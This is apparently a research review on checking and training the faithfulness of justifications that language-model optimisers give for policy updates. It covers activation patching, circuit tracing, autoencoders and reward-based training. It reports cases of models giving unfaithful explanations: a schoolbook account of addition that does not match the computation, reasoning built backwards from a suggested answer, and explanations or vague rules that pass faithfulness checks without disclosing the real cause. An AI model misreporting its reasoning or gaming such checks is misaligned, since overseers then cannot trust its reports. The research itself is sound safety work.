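All of these tests require many calls to the model, because the same prompt can produce a different update each time. Suppose a weight varies across replies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 at the 5% significance level. The tester then needs about 44 replies to each version of the prompt, or 88 in total. Testing one claim from each of 400 rounds would take about 35,000 calls, compared with 400 for the search itself. A tester would probably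 check only a sample of the updates, chosen at random or because they looked risky.

An altered history may also contain a score that the policy could not have received. The swap in the example gives a score of −5,611.77 to the policy with parameters 2.4, 2.2 and −0.5. In Mountain Car, that policy can never output a force above about 3.5, so it can't lose more than about 1,250 points. A model that recognised the task might treat the row as an error. The tester could instead run the old policies in a simulator with different physics, such as a heavier cart, and use the real scores, but the trend they want to reverse might not reverse there.

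Results are hardest to interpret when the model's behavior doesn't change. If the tester deletes the stated optimum and the model still explores, the stated optimum may have been its reason the first time and poor scores its reason the second time. The tester could remove both, but would first have to think of poor scores as a possible reason.

A remembered solution is even harder to test for, because it isn't in the prompt and editing can't remove it. Rescaling the parameters, as Irshayyid and colleagues did for privacy, may help. If the program doubles a weight in the prompt, a model that relies on the scores should propose 2.8 instead of 1.4, while a model that relies on memory may still propose 1.4. But the model could also remember a more general rule, such as that a controller should react strongly to a falling pole, and apply it just as easily to the rescaled numbers.

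## Can interpretability methods reveal the computation behind an update?

A remembered solution can influence an update only through the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Interpretability researchers read and alter those numbers directly, which requires access to the model's internals. It also helps to know roughly what to look for.

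### Three ways to arrive at 1.4

Suppose an optimiser model reads a cart-pole history and proposes a weight of 1.4 on the pole's angular velocity. It could have got there in at least three ways, each with its own faithful justification:

| How the model reached 1.4 | A faithful justification | What its activations should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Copied 1.3 from the best policy and nudged it | "Changed the best policy slightly" | One row of the history |
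| Estimated a trend | "Higher values have scored better" | The scores in many rows |
| Recalled a known solution | "Weights like this usually balance a pole" | Signs that the task is cart-pole |

The model could also mix these, or use different ones for different parameters.

Copying is the simplest strategy. *Induction heads*, a well-studied component of transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), find earlier text that resembles the current text and repeat what followed it. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes the hypothesis that much of what models learn from examples in a prompt is a looser version of this, in which the model finds the most similar example and reuses its answer. The small transformers trained for that paper learned to copy, but they also learned other strategies.

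When large models predict numbers, they can combine information from many examples instead of copying the nearest one. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models up to 49 input-output pairs from an unknown function and asked for the output at a new input. The models' errors were well below those expected from reusing the nearest example's output. They were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that was given the type of function in advance. But the functions had at most four input variables, and predicting a score for given parameters is easier than choosing parameters that will score well.

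### Do models run gradient descent as they read?

One proposal is that transformers learn from the examples in a prompt by carrying out a form of gradient descent on them. Researchers usually study this with linear regression because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the right answers are known, so they can check which algorithm a transformer's predictions match.

Take three examples of the rule y = 2x, with inputs 1, 2 and −1 and outputs 2, 4 and −2. Gradient descent starts with a guess of w = 0 for the slope and repeats one line:

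w ← w − (η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

N is the number of examples and η sets the step length. With η at 0.25, the first step gives a slope of 1 and the second gives 1.5, on the way to 2. After the first step, the prediction for a new input x is:

(η/N) Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can compute this sum. It compares the current position with each earlier one, which corresponds to xᵢ·x, and adds up what the earlier positions hold, weighted by how well they match. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) describes how von Oswald and colleagues chose a simplified layer's weights by hand so that it performs exactly one such step.

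Shen and colleagues doubt that large pretrained models carry out gradient descent in this way. The supporting experiments trained transformers only on regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. At the size of Meta's open model LLaMA-7B, the hand-built version would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its weight tables to be zero, and the real model's tables are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole batch also gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when Shen and colleagues gave it the same eight examples in ten different orders.

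They call the equivalence an open hypothesis, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still calls the mechanism an open question. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites further evidence against a single algorithm. Transformers trained for regression fail when the kind of prompt changes, and language models appear to solve arithmetic problems with a collection of memorised heuristics.

Even if an optimiser model did run gradient descent in this sense, its justification would not be a gradient. The slope w is part of the model's internal guess about how scores depend on parameters, while the policy gradient changes the policy itself. A model could estimate the slope correctly and still propose an update that doesn't follow from it, much as Gemma 2 identified the right button but pressed another.

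### Is the cited trend represented?

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of perhaps several thousand activations for every token. A *linear probe* tests whether one of these lists contains a particular piece of information. To check a justification that cites a trend in params[2], a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write a few thousand reward histories. In half of them, higher values of params[2] go with higher scores, and in the other half with lower ones.
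2. Run the optimiser model on each history and record its activations, h, at one layer, just before it writes params[2].
3. Fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that w·h + b is positive for rising trends and negative for falling ones.
4. Test the fitted formula on new histories.

If a linear probe correctly predicts the direction of the trend from a layer's activations 95% of the time, that information is present at that layer. If the probe does no better than chance at any layer, a justification that cites the trend becomes doubtful, although the model might encode the direction in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

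A probe could also help show whether the model recognises cart-pole when the prompt doesn't name it, a question Zhou and colleagues left open. A researcher could train a probe to tell prompts about cart-pole from prompts about other control tasks, then apply it to the plain version of Prompted Policy Search.

Neither result would show that the model uses the information. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a probe on a small reasoning model solving maths problems. At each paragraph break, the probe estimated whether the model was about to begin a check that would correct a wrong answer. It separated these breaks from others fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, which means that given one break of each kind, it would rank them correctly 84% of the time. But neither of the two ways Vitenko tried to suppress only the unnecessary checks gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length. An optimiser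 model could likewise represent a trend in the scores but set params[2] for some other reason.

### Swapping in a state from another history

*Activation patching* directly tests whether the model uses information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on the original history and on one with the trend reversed, and saves the activations from both runs. The researcher then repeats the original run but replaces the activations at one layer and one token with those from the reversed run. If the proposal moves towards what the reversed history produced, the replaced activations carry information that the model uses.

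Suppose params[2] averages 0.3 with the original history, 3.3 with the reversed one, and 2.4 after the swap. The swap has then raised the average by 2.1, which is 70% of the 3.0 increase from reversing the whole history. Repeating the swap at different layers and tokens would show where the scores begin to affect the number. The location matters because the last layer's activations, just before the model writes the number, largely encode the number itself. Swapping them would change the proposal regardless of what had led to it.

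The two histories also have to line up token by token. Swapping −571.42 and −5,611.77 could change the position of every later token, so the researcher would do better to swap scores with the same number of tokens.

Patching could also test whether the state behind the parameters in Prompted Policy Search shapes the justification that follows them, which is hard to test by editing the prompt. The researcher could force the model to keep its original parameters on line 1, replace the state that represents the trend with one that represents the reversed trend, and let the model write line 2. If the justification now refers to the reversed trend, that state influences the words directly. If the justification doesn't change, the model may be constructing a reason to fit the parameters it has already written.

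The swapped state should come from a real run rather than an approximation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trained a module to edit a model's activations to resemble those from an altered prompt. Activations that were numerically close to the real ones often failed to reproduce the behaviour, and training the module to match the model's output probabilities worked better.

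### How a model adds 36 and 59

Probes and patches test ideas a researcher already has, while circuit tracing can suggest new ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

A single neuron in a language model is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model* that approximates the original using 30 million *features*. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they add error terms to correct the replacement's errors and copy the original's attention patterns. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. These contributions form an *attribution graph*, which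 they prune to its most important parts.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by intervening in the original model. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

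For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One works with approximate values, and its features respond first to adding something near 57, then to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and finally to a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. It leads to a memorised entry for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, then to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

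Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths, with no sign of carrying.

The researchers also tested the memorised entry on a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The model used the entry for 6 and 9 to reach 1995. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

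This is the closest known parallel to an unfaithful justification of a numerical update. The schoolbook account is correct arithmetic, and most readers would find it plausible. It matches part of the computation, since the model did look up 6 plus 9. But the model did not carry the one, which is the step that makes the account a method for adding two-digit numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by whatever method training produced, and learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write. "Raised the weight because higher values scored better" is the textbook account of optimisation, just as carrying is the textbook account of addition.

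The parallel is limited because models see correct sums constantly in training, whereas the best weights for a new machine may appear nowhere in it. The example also comes from one small model, and a graph that misses part of the computation can't rule out carrying in that part. But other models also provide evidence for the broader point. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers along a helix and proposed that they add by manipulating it, which is not the method taught in school either.

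Reasons written before an answer can still be made to fit it. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, a user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had obtained this by working backwards from 4. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the steps led to the new answer. An optimiser model that writes an analysis before its parameters, as in *SAS-Prompt*, could similarly build the analysis around values it was already likely to output.

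In a policy updater, an attribution graph might show whether a weight of 1.4 came from features for a rising trend, for the number 1.3, or for cart-pole. The features may be general enough for this, since one of Haiku's addition features was also active on a simple trend, a table of monthly costs that rose by a nearly constant amount. But the method treats attention as given, and attention determines which rows of the history the model draws on. The graph could therefore show that the model used the best row without showing why it used that row.

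### Turning activations into text

Other methods produce descriptions that anyone can read. The simplest, the logit lens, lists the tokens that a model would favour if it skipped its remaining layers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with natural-language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

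Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the last of these at Anthropic. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives one list of activations, h, and writes a short text, z. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error:

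‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbaliser is rewarded when the reconstructor succeeds, so it learns to write texts that carry information about h. Because the formula doesn't require readable English, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means perfect recovery.

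One of their cases resembles that of an optimiser model that disregards its scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this interpretation. The same combination of methods might reveal that an optimiser model had settled on a remembered weight before it read the history.

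Researchers can also edit the text and feed the change back into the model. In *VERS*, published in November 2026, Vitenko did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that often interrupts its own reasoning with paragraphs that open with doubt, such as "Wait". At a paragraph break, the verbaliser described the model's state, and the last part of the description predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of a doubtful paragraph, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state at that one break. A second edit predicted that the solution would simply continue. Vitenko applied each edit at 200 breaks where the model had originally carried on and 200 where it had written "Wait". These are the shares of next paragraphs that opened with doubt:

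| Added at the break | Where the model had carried on | Where it had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of equal size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had its intended effect, and random changes of the same size had much smaller effects. So the reconstructor can turn the meaning of a sentence into a state that alters the model's next step. The result is weaker evidence that the original descriptions were accurate, because both replacement sentences were fixed templates and Vitenko did not test whether hand-written text without the verbaliser's description would have worked as well.

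The same procedure could be used on a policy updater. A researcher could change "higher values score better" to "higher values score worse" in a description of the optimiser model's state and see whether the proposed weight falls. In a similar test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's state, odd numbers became much more common.

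### Are these descriptions faithful?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing activations from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify them. The text might still be wrong about what the activations do.

They accept that the reward experiment shows a causal connection between the state and the model's choice. But they point out that the added difference may act like a new sentence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards. This distinction may matter less to a supervisor than to a philosopher. If reversing a described trend reliably reverses the update, the description has identified something the update depends on, whether or not it counts as a belief.

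False details are a more immediate problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, one verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. In a description of an optimiser model's state, the claim that the model is comparing scores might therefore be trustworthy, but not the claim that 1.3 scored 412. Vitenko's autoencoder scored 0.30 when recovering activations from reasoning, compared with 0.63 for those from web pages and chats. A long list of decimals may be even less like the text it was trained on.

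The central claim of a justification is usually causal, and interpretability tools seem weakest on causal claims. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from language models and tested which changes to the prompt affected it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

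A second model then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into labelled features) than with the conversation alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their result is therefore evidence against checking a stated reason by reading activations, but not against checking it by changing them.

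Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar limit in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a mark beside the right option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. Another model had to judge from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Supplying activations from more layers and positions improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one. Training beyond the early stages didn't improve it either. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Rewarding true statements and penalising false ones reduced errors only in claims that could be checked against the text, and a claim about why the model chose 1.4 can't be checked that way.

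### Reporting a planted state

Researchers can ask the model itself about its activations instead of training a second model to read them. One way to check its answer is to plant a known state in it. Researchers find the direction in which activations shift when a text concerns some concept, add that direction while the model is doing something else, and ask the model what it detects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes name the planted concept.

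Explaining a policy update requires more than naming one concept. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes an experiment in which models learned to solve chess puzzles, move through a grid world, look up facts in two steps and sort lists, all without writing out their reasoning. The models then struggled to describe how they had done these tasks. Explaining how a proposal was worked out from a reward history seems closer to explaining chess or sorting than to reporting fixed weights, which GPT-4o partly succeeded in doing, because the model would have to describe a sequence of steps.

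Planting a state could still be a good way to test justifications, because the researcher would know part of the true cause. For example, the researcher could add the direction for "higher values of params[2] score better" while the optimiser model reads a history with no trend. If params[2] rises, the planted state was responsible. A justification based on a rising trend would be partly faithful but incorrect, since the scores contain no such trend. If the model explains the change as a need to explore, the justification is unfaithful. The researcher would have to rule out that the planted direction merely makes the model write about trends, for instance by testing it on tasks with no parameters.

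### Closed models and long histories

No published study appears to have used any of these methods on a language model that updates policies. Part of the reason is that most of the results for Prompted Policy Search come from GPT-4o, whose activations only OpenAI can inspect. But Abu Hara and colleagues used the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model for R2PO, and Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-14B model. Both models have public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could study them.

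The methods require different amounts of preparation. Probing requires labelled histories, patching only pairs of runs, and circuit tracing a trained replacement model. A natural language autoencoder requires two trained copies of the model under study, although Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* provides code and a public interface for several open models.

Circuit tracing is also slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those prompts were far shorter than a reward history. They usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, not counting the experiments to confirm their interpretation. Each graph explains a single token, so even one graph for each of the ten cart-pole parameters would take 10 to 20 hours per update. A full history of 400 policies would contain well over 10,000 tokens,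 and the influence of any one score might be too small to remain in the graph after pruning.

Activation patching on an open model looks like the most practical place to start, using a history of perhaps a dozen rows with a trend in one parameter. It would directly measure how changing the activations affects the proposed numbers, without relying on anyone's description of those activations. The result would apply only to that model and that length of history. Given 300 rows, the same model might copy the best row instead of estimating a trend.

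## Can a system be trained to explain itself faithfully?

Researchers can turn almost any test of faithfulness into a training method. The model writes several explanations, a program scores each one on the test, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning in which the explanations are the actions. The main risk is that the model learns to pass the test without reporting what produced its output.

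### Rewarding disclosure

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* applies this method to two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers inserted either a random word or a remark, such as a teacher's supposed opinion, into multiple-choice questions. An insertion counted as influential if it changed the model's answer. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. Influential and uninfluential insertions were equally common, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn the reward only half the time.

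The researchers measured the result with Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether insertions changed the answer and whether explanations mentioned them:

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, remarks | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, remarks | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

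A score of 0.664 means the model handles about 83% of cases correctly, if errors fall evenly on influential and uninfluential insertions. The highest score, 0.691, came from datasets not used in training, but it is an exception. With random words, neither model did much better than chance on new datasets.

The gains on remarks may also come from a shortcut. Every remark recommended a wrong answer, so a model could score well by mentioning the remark whenever its answer matched the remark's recommendation, without knowing how it reached that answer. An optimiser model could likewise cite a trend whenever its new parameters happened to follow one.

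A model that has learned to disclose insertions in general should also disclose a kind it wasn't trained on. According to the paper's text, Llama did this to some extent, scoring 0.178 on remarks after training on random words. But the paper's table gives only 0.057 for that test and lists 0.178 for the reverse, training on remarks and testing on random words.

The test for a mention is also crude, because it only checks whether the inserted word appears. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give someone directions, and the model must choose what Remy will want to do next. Llama originally chose giving directions in an organised fashion. When the researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" into that option, the model switched to making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would not worry about accuracy or about a "tutorially" organised fashion. This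 explanation received the full reward even though it contradicts the answer and doesn't mention that the odd word changed it.

The researchers labelled the insertions as influential or not only once, before training. Some labels may have become outdated as the model changed, and they warn that part of the gain may come from the model's answers shifting towards the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of mentioning one wrongly but gives a supervisor less to read.

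The method suits justifications like those in Prompted Policy Search. The model gives its answer first, and the reward applies only to the explanation that follows. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this, but when asked to explain an answer, they still failed to mention the influences they could now detect.

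### Giving the model examples to imitate

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used examples instead of rewards. To build them, they measured how much each word in a text influenced the model's answer:

influence of a word = P(answer | text) − P(answer | text with the word hidden)

Doi and colleagues measured a word's influence by hiding it and seeing how much the model's probability for its original answer fell. If a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative with a probability of 0.95, and hiding "hate" lowers this to 0.40, the influence of "hate" is 0.55. They used the most influential word to write explanations in three styles. The first names the word, the second blanks it out of the sentence, and the third replaces it with a word that should change the answer. They counted an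 explanation as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. For the larger of two models on a sentiment task, the share rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for explanations that named an influential word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for those that blanked it out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for those that replaced it. Training on one style also improved the others, so the models seem to have learned more than a format. However, all three styles depend on finding an influential word, and all three tests check whether editing that word changes the answer.

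Most explanations in the first two styles still failed. Even the training examples in those styles passed only about a third of the time, presumably because a single word rarely decides an answer. Policy updates that draw on many scores would have the same problem.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses simulatability as a training target. The model describes its behaviour in one conversation and behaves in another, and the reward measures how well the description predicts the behaviour.

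Their first experiment involves numbers. A Llama model learned to imitate 100 biased coins by writing out sequences of heads and tails. For half the coins, it saw only sequences and never the probability of heads. Pres and colleagues then asked the model to state the probability, p, for 40 of these coins. If the model's own sequence for a coin contained h heads and t tails, the reward was:

[h · ln p + t · ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

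For a sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails, the reward is −0.69 for stating 0.5, −0.76 for stating 0.9, and −0.61, the highest possible, for stating 0.7. The model therefore does best by stating the figure that matches its behaviour, and the program can score the statement without a judge.

Pres and colleagues tested the model on ten coins they had held back. Agreement between the stated probabilities and the model's own sequences, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

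In the second experiment, the model wrote a rule in ordinary language describing which requests it would refuse in a given category. Eight copies of the model, each prompted differently, judged whether its responses followed the rule. As a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to its rule. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. It also complied with 99% of the requests that its rule allowed.

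Vague rules can also earn this kind of reward. Without safeguards, the model tended to give "be safe" as its principle in every category, which may be accurate but predicts almost nothing. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific criteria and gave the judges conflicting ethical outlooks.

Some rules still satisfied the judges without being informative. Both before and after training, the model agreed to write a company policy that gave an assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Before training, its rule for requests about AI and human control excluded statements about its own inner workings, and none of the judges accepted the response as following that rule. After training, the rule excluded instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. All eight judges accepted the response, although they had been instructed to reject any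 rule that addressed a different topic. An optimiser model could similarly give an uninformative justification, such as "Changed the weights to improve the score", after every update.

The reward also needs examples on both sides of a rule. If the model complies with every request in training, a vague rule can score as well as a precise one. Pres and colleagues had this problem with a more permissive model. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

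Self-CTRL can instead train the behaviour to match the explanation. This cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful responses from 15% to 0.5%. A policy updater would be trained to propose updates that fit its stated reasons. Pres and colleagues warn that this may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. Such strategies could easily include a good set of controller weights.

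### One measure rises and another falls

A model that improves on one measure of faithfulness may not improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models on one measure at a time and then tested them on others. Four of the measures alter the model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. For a fifth measure, the researchers alter the model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then check whether the answer changes.

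Training on one of the four measures that alter the text improved another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. These two measures conflict because a model scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same and on inserted mistakes if its answer changes. Sun and colleagues also merged pairs of separately trained Llama models. This raised most scores further, but all six merged models did worse on paraphrasing than the untrained model.

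Training on the text also improved the parameter-based measure in 40 of 48 cases, but the gains varied widely. On a set of science questions, training on dots achieved 83% of the gain from training on the parameter-based measure directly, while training on inserted mistakes achieved about a fifth. Some models got worse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this study, reports that five of the eight cases without improvement came from one model on one set of logic questions.

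Training on the parameter-based measure transferred more reliably, improving the other measures in 47 of 55 cases. This suggests it is the best training target, but Sun and colleagues warn that it is difficult to apply to mathematics, because numbers and operators are used everywhere and making a model unlearn them may disrupt unrelated calculations. The measure would therefore be hard to use on policy updates, which consist largely of numbers.

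A certifier who uses a single measure learns little beyond how the system performs on that measure. A manufacturer could train a model on inserted mistakes and submit an excellent score on that test, even though the model's answers had become less stable when its reasoning was reworded. The certifier would do better to use several measures and keep at least one out of the manufacturer's training.

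Even then, a higher score does not mean a better explanation. In one example from the thesis, a model had to choose the wheel that would stop a car fastest. Before training, its reasoning favoured dry brake pads, but it answered wet ones. After training, it still answered wet pads, and its reasoning now claimed that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The score on the test that cuts reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning and the answer now agreed, but both were wrong, so a certifier has to check correctness separately.

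### Better driving without better reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from control. It studied driving models that receive camera images, write out their reasoning, and then output a path for the car as a series of points. The language model is itself the policy, and its reasoning is about a single manoeuvre, not a policy update. But reinforcement learning updates the policy, so the researchers could check whether the reasoning improved along with the driving.

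The researchers used 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it matched the scene. The researchers also measured how far each version's path was from the recorded driver's.

The trained model's sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred its reasoning. But it also often fell when neither version's reasoning matched the scene, and even when the earlier version's reasoning was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair given 200 samples split into several groups. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat better performance as evidence of better explanations.

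### Pinocchio's five checks

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect inconsistencies in a driving model's output. It makes five checks:

1. Does the description of the scene match the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the chosen manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path match the justification directly?

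The fifth check can catch errors that the fourth misses. For example, the manoeuvre label "speed adaptation" could mean either slowing down or speeding up, even when the justification clearly calls for slowing down.

For each check, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of the five probabilities. If all five are 0.9, the total is −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the total falls to −2.72, so a single inconsistency lowers the reward sharply even when the rest of the reasoning is consistent.

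Foutter and colleagues combined this reward with one for accurate paths and compared the result with other kinds of training, all from the same starting model. These are results from about 20,000 driving scenarios in Germany, where a lower path error is better:

| What the training rewarded | Path error | Passed all five checks | Description matches image | Path matches justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
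| Starting model | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning that predicts the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The gains of 4% and 18% in the paper's abstract are percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. However, the path error was about 4% higher than with training on accurate paths alone. Pinocchio's main advantage was in matching the path to the reasoning, while training on expert reasoning produced better descriptions of the scene.

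These gains partly depend on the judgement of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio and judged the final results. In a sample of 100 outputs, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. This agreement is reasonably good, but the driving model may also have learned some of Gemini's particular preferences.

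The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 driving scenes. They counted a response as successful if the reasoning recognised the hazard and the path responded to it for that reason. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about five scenes to three, which chance could easily explain.

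After training for consistency, the model's path responded appropriately to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8%), compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. But in roughly 16 of those 21 scenes, its reasoning did not properly account for the response.

### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues define a driving model as faithful if its path comes entirely through its written reasoning. The image leads to the description, the description to the justification, the justification to the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre to the path. If each step follows from the one before, a perfect critic will find no inconsistencies, so any inconsistency it does find shows that the model is not faithful in this sense.

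Passing all five checks does not prove that the reasoning affected the car's path. A model could compute the path directly from the image and separately write a description, justification and manoeuvre that fit it. To tell whether it had done so, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" in the written reasoning and seeing whether the path turns. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical as a direct training target, so they use consistency instead.

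Consistency is necessary for faithfulness only under their fairly strict definition, which assumes that the reasoning is sound as well as influential. Suppose a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that a pedestrian is ahead, and brakes for that reason. The explanation reports what produced the action, so it is faithful in the ordinary sense, but it fails the first check because there is no pedestrian. Pinocchio's checks therefore test both correctness and consistency. Both are useful to a supervisor, but a low score could mean that the model faithfully reported a mistaken reason.

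### Training an optimiser model to justify its updates

No published study appears to have trained an optimiser model to justify its updates faithfully. A natural next step would be to add rewards for the justification to Zhou and colleagues' training of Qwen2.5-14B. At least two rewards would be needed, one for accuracy about what a new weight will do and another for accuracy about why the model chose it, because these are separate questions.

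The first reward would be for predicting the effect of each change. A justification might include the forecast "Raising this weight from 1.0 to 1.4 will lengthen the average episode from 210 steps to 260." Prompted Policy Search already runs every new policy for 20 episodes, so the program could score the forecast for the whole update at no extra cost:

reward = −(forecast − measured average)²

If the measured average is 240, a forecast of 260 scores −400 and a forecast of 245 scores −25. As with the coins, the best strategy is to report the model's actual estimate. A perfect forecast scores only 0, so a justification with no forecast would need a fixed penalty larger than the penalty for any likely error. Otherwise the model would learn to leave the forecast out. If an update changes all ten cart-pole parameters, the program would also have to test each change separately. That would take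 another 200 episodes, which is practical in a simulator but perhaps not on a real machine.

Training should hold the proposed parameters fixed and adjust only the justification. Otherwise, the model could earn this reward by proposing tiny changes whose effects are easy to predict.

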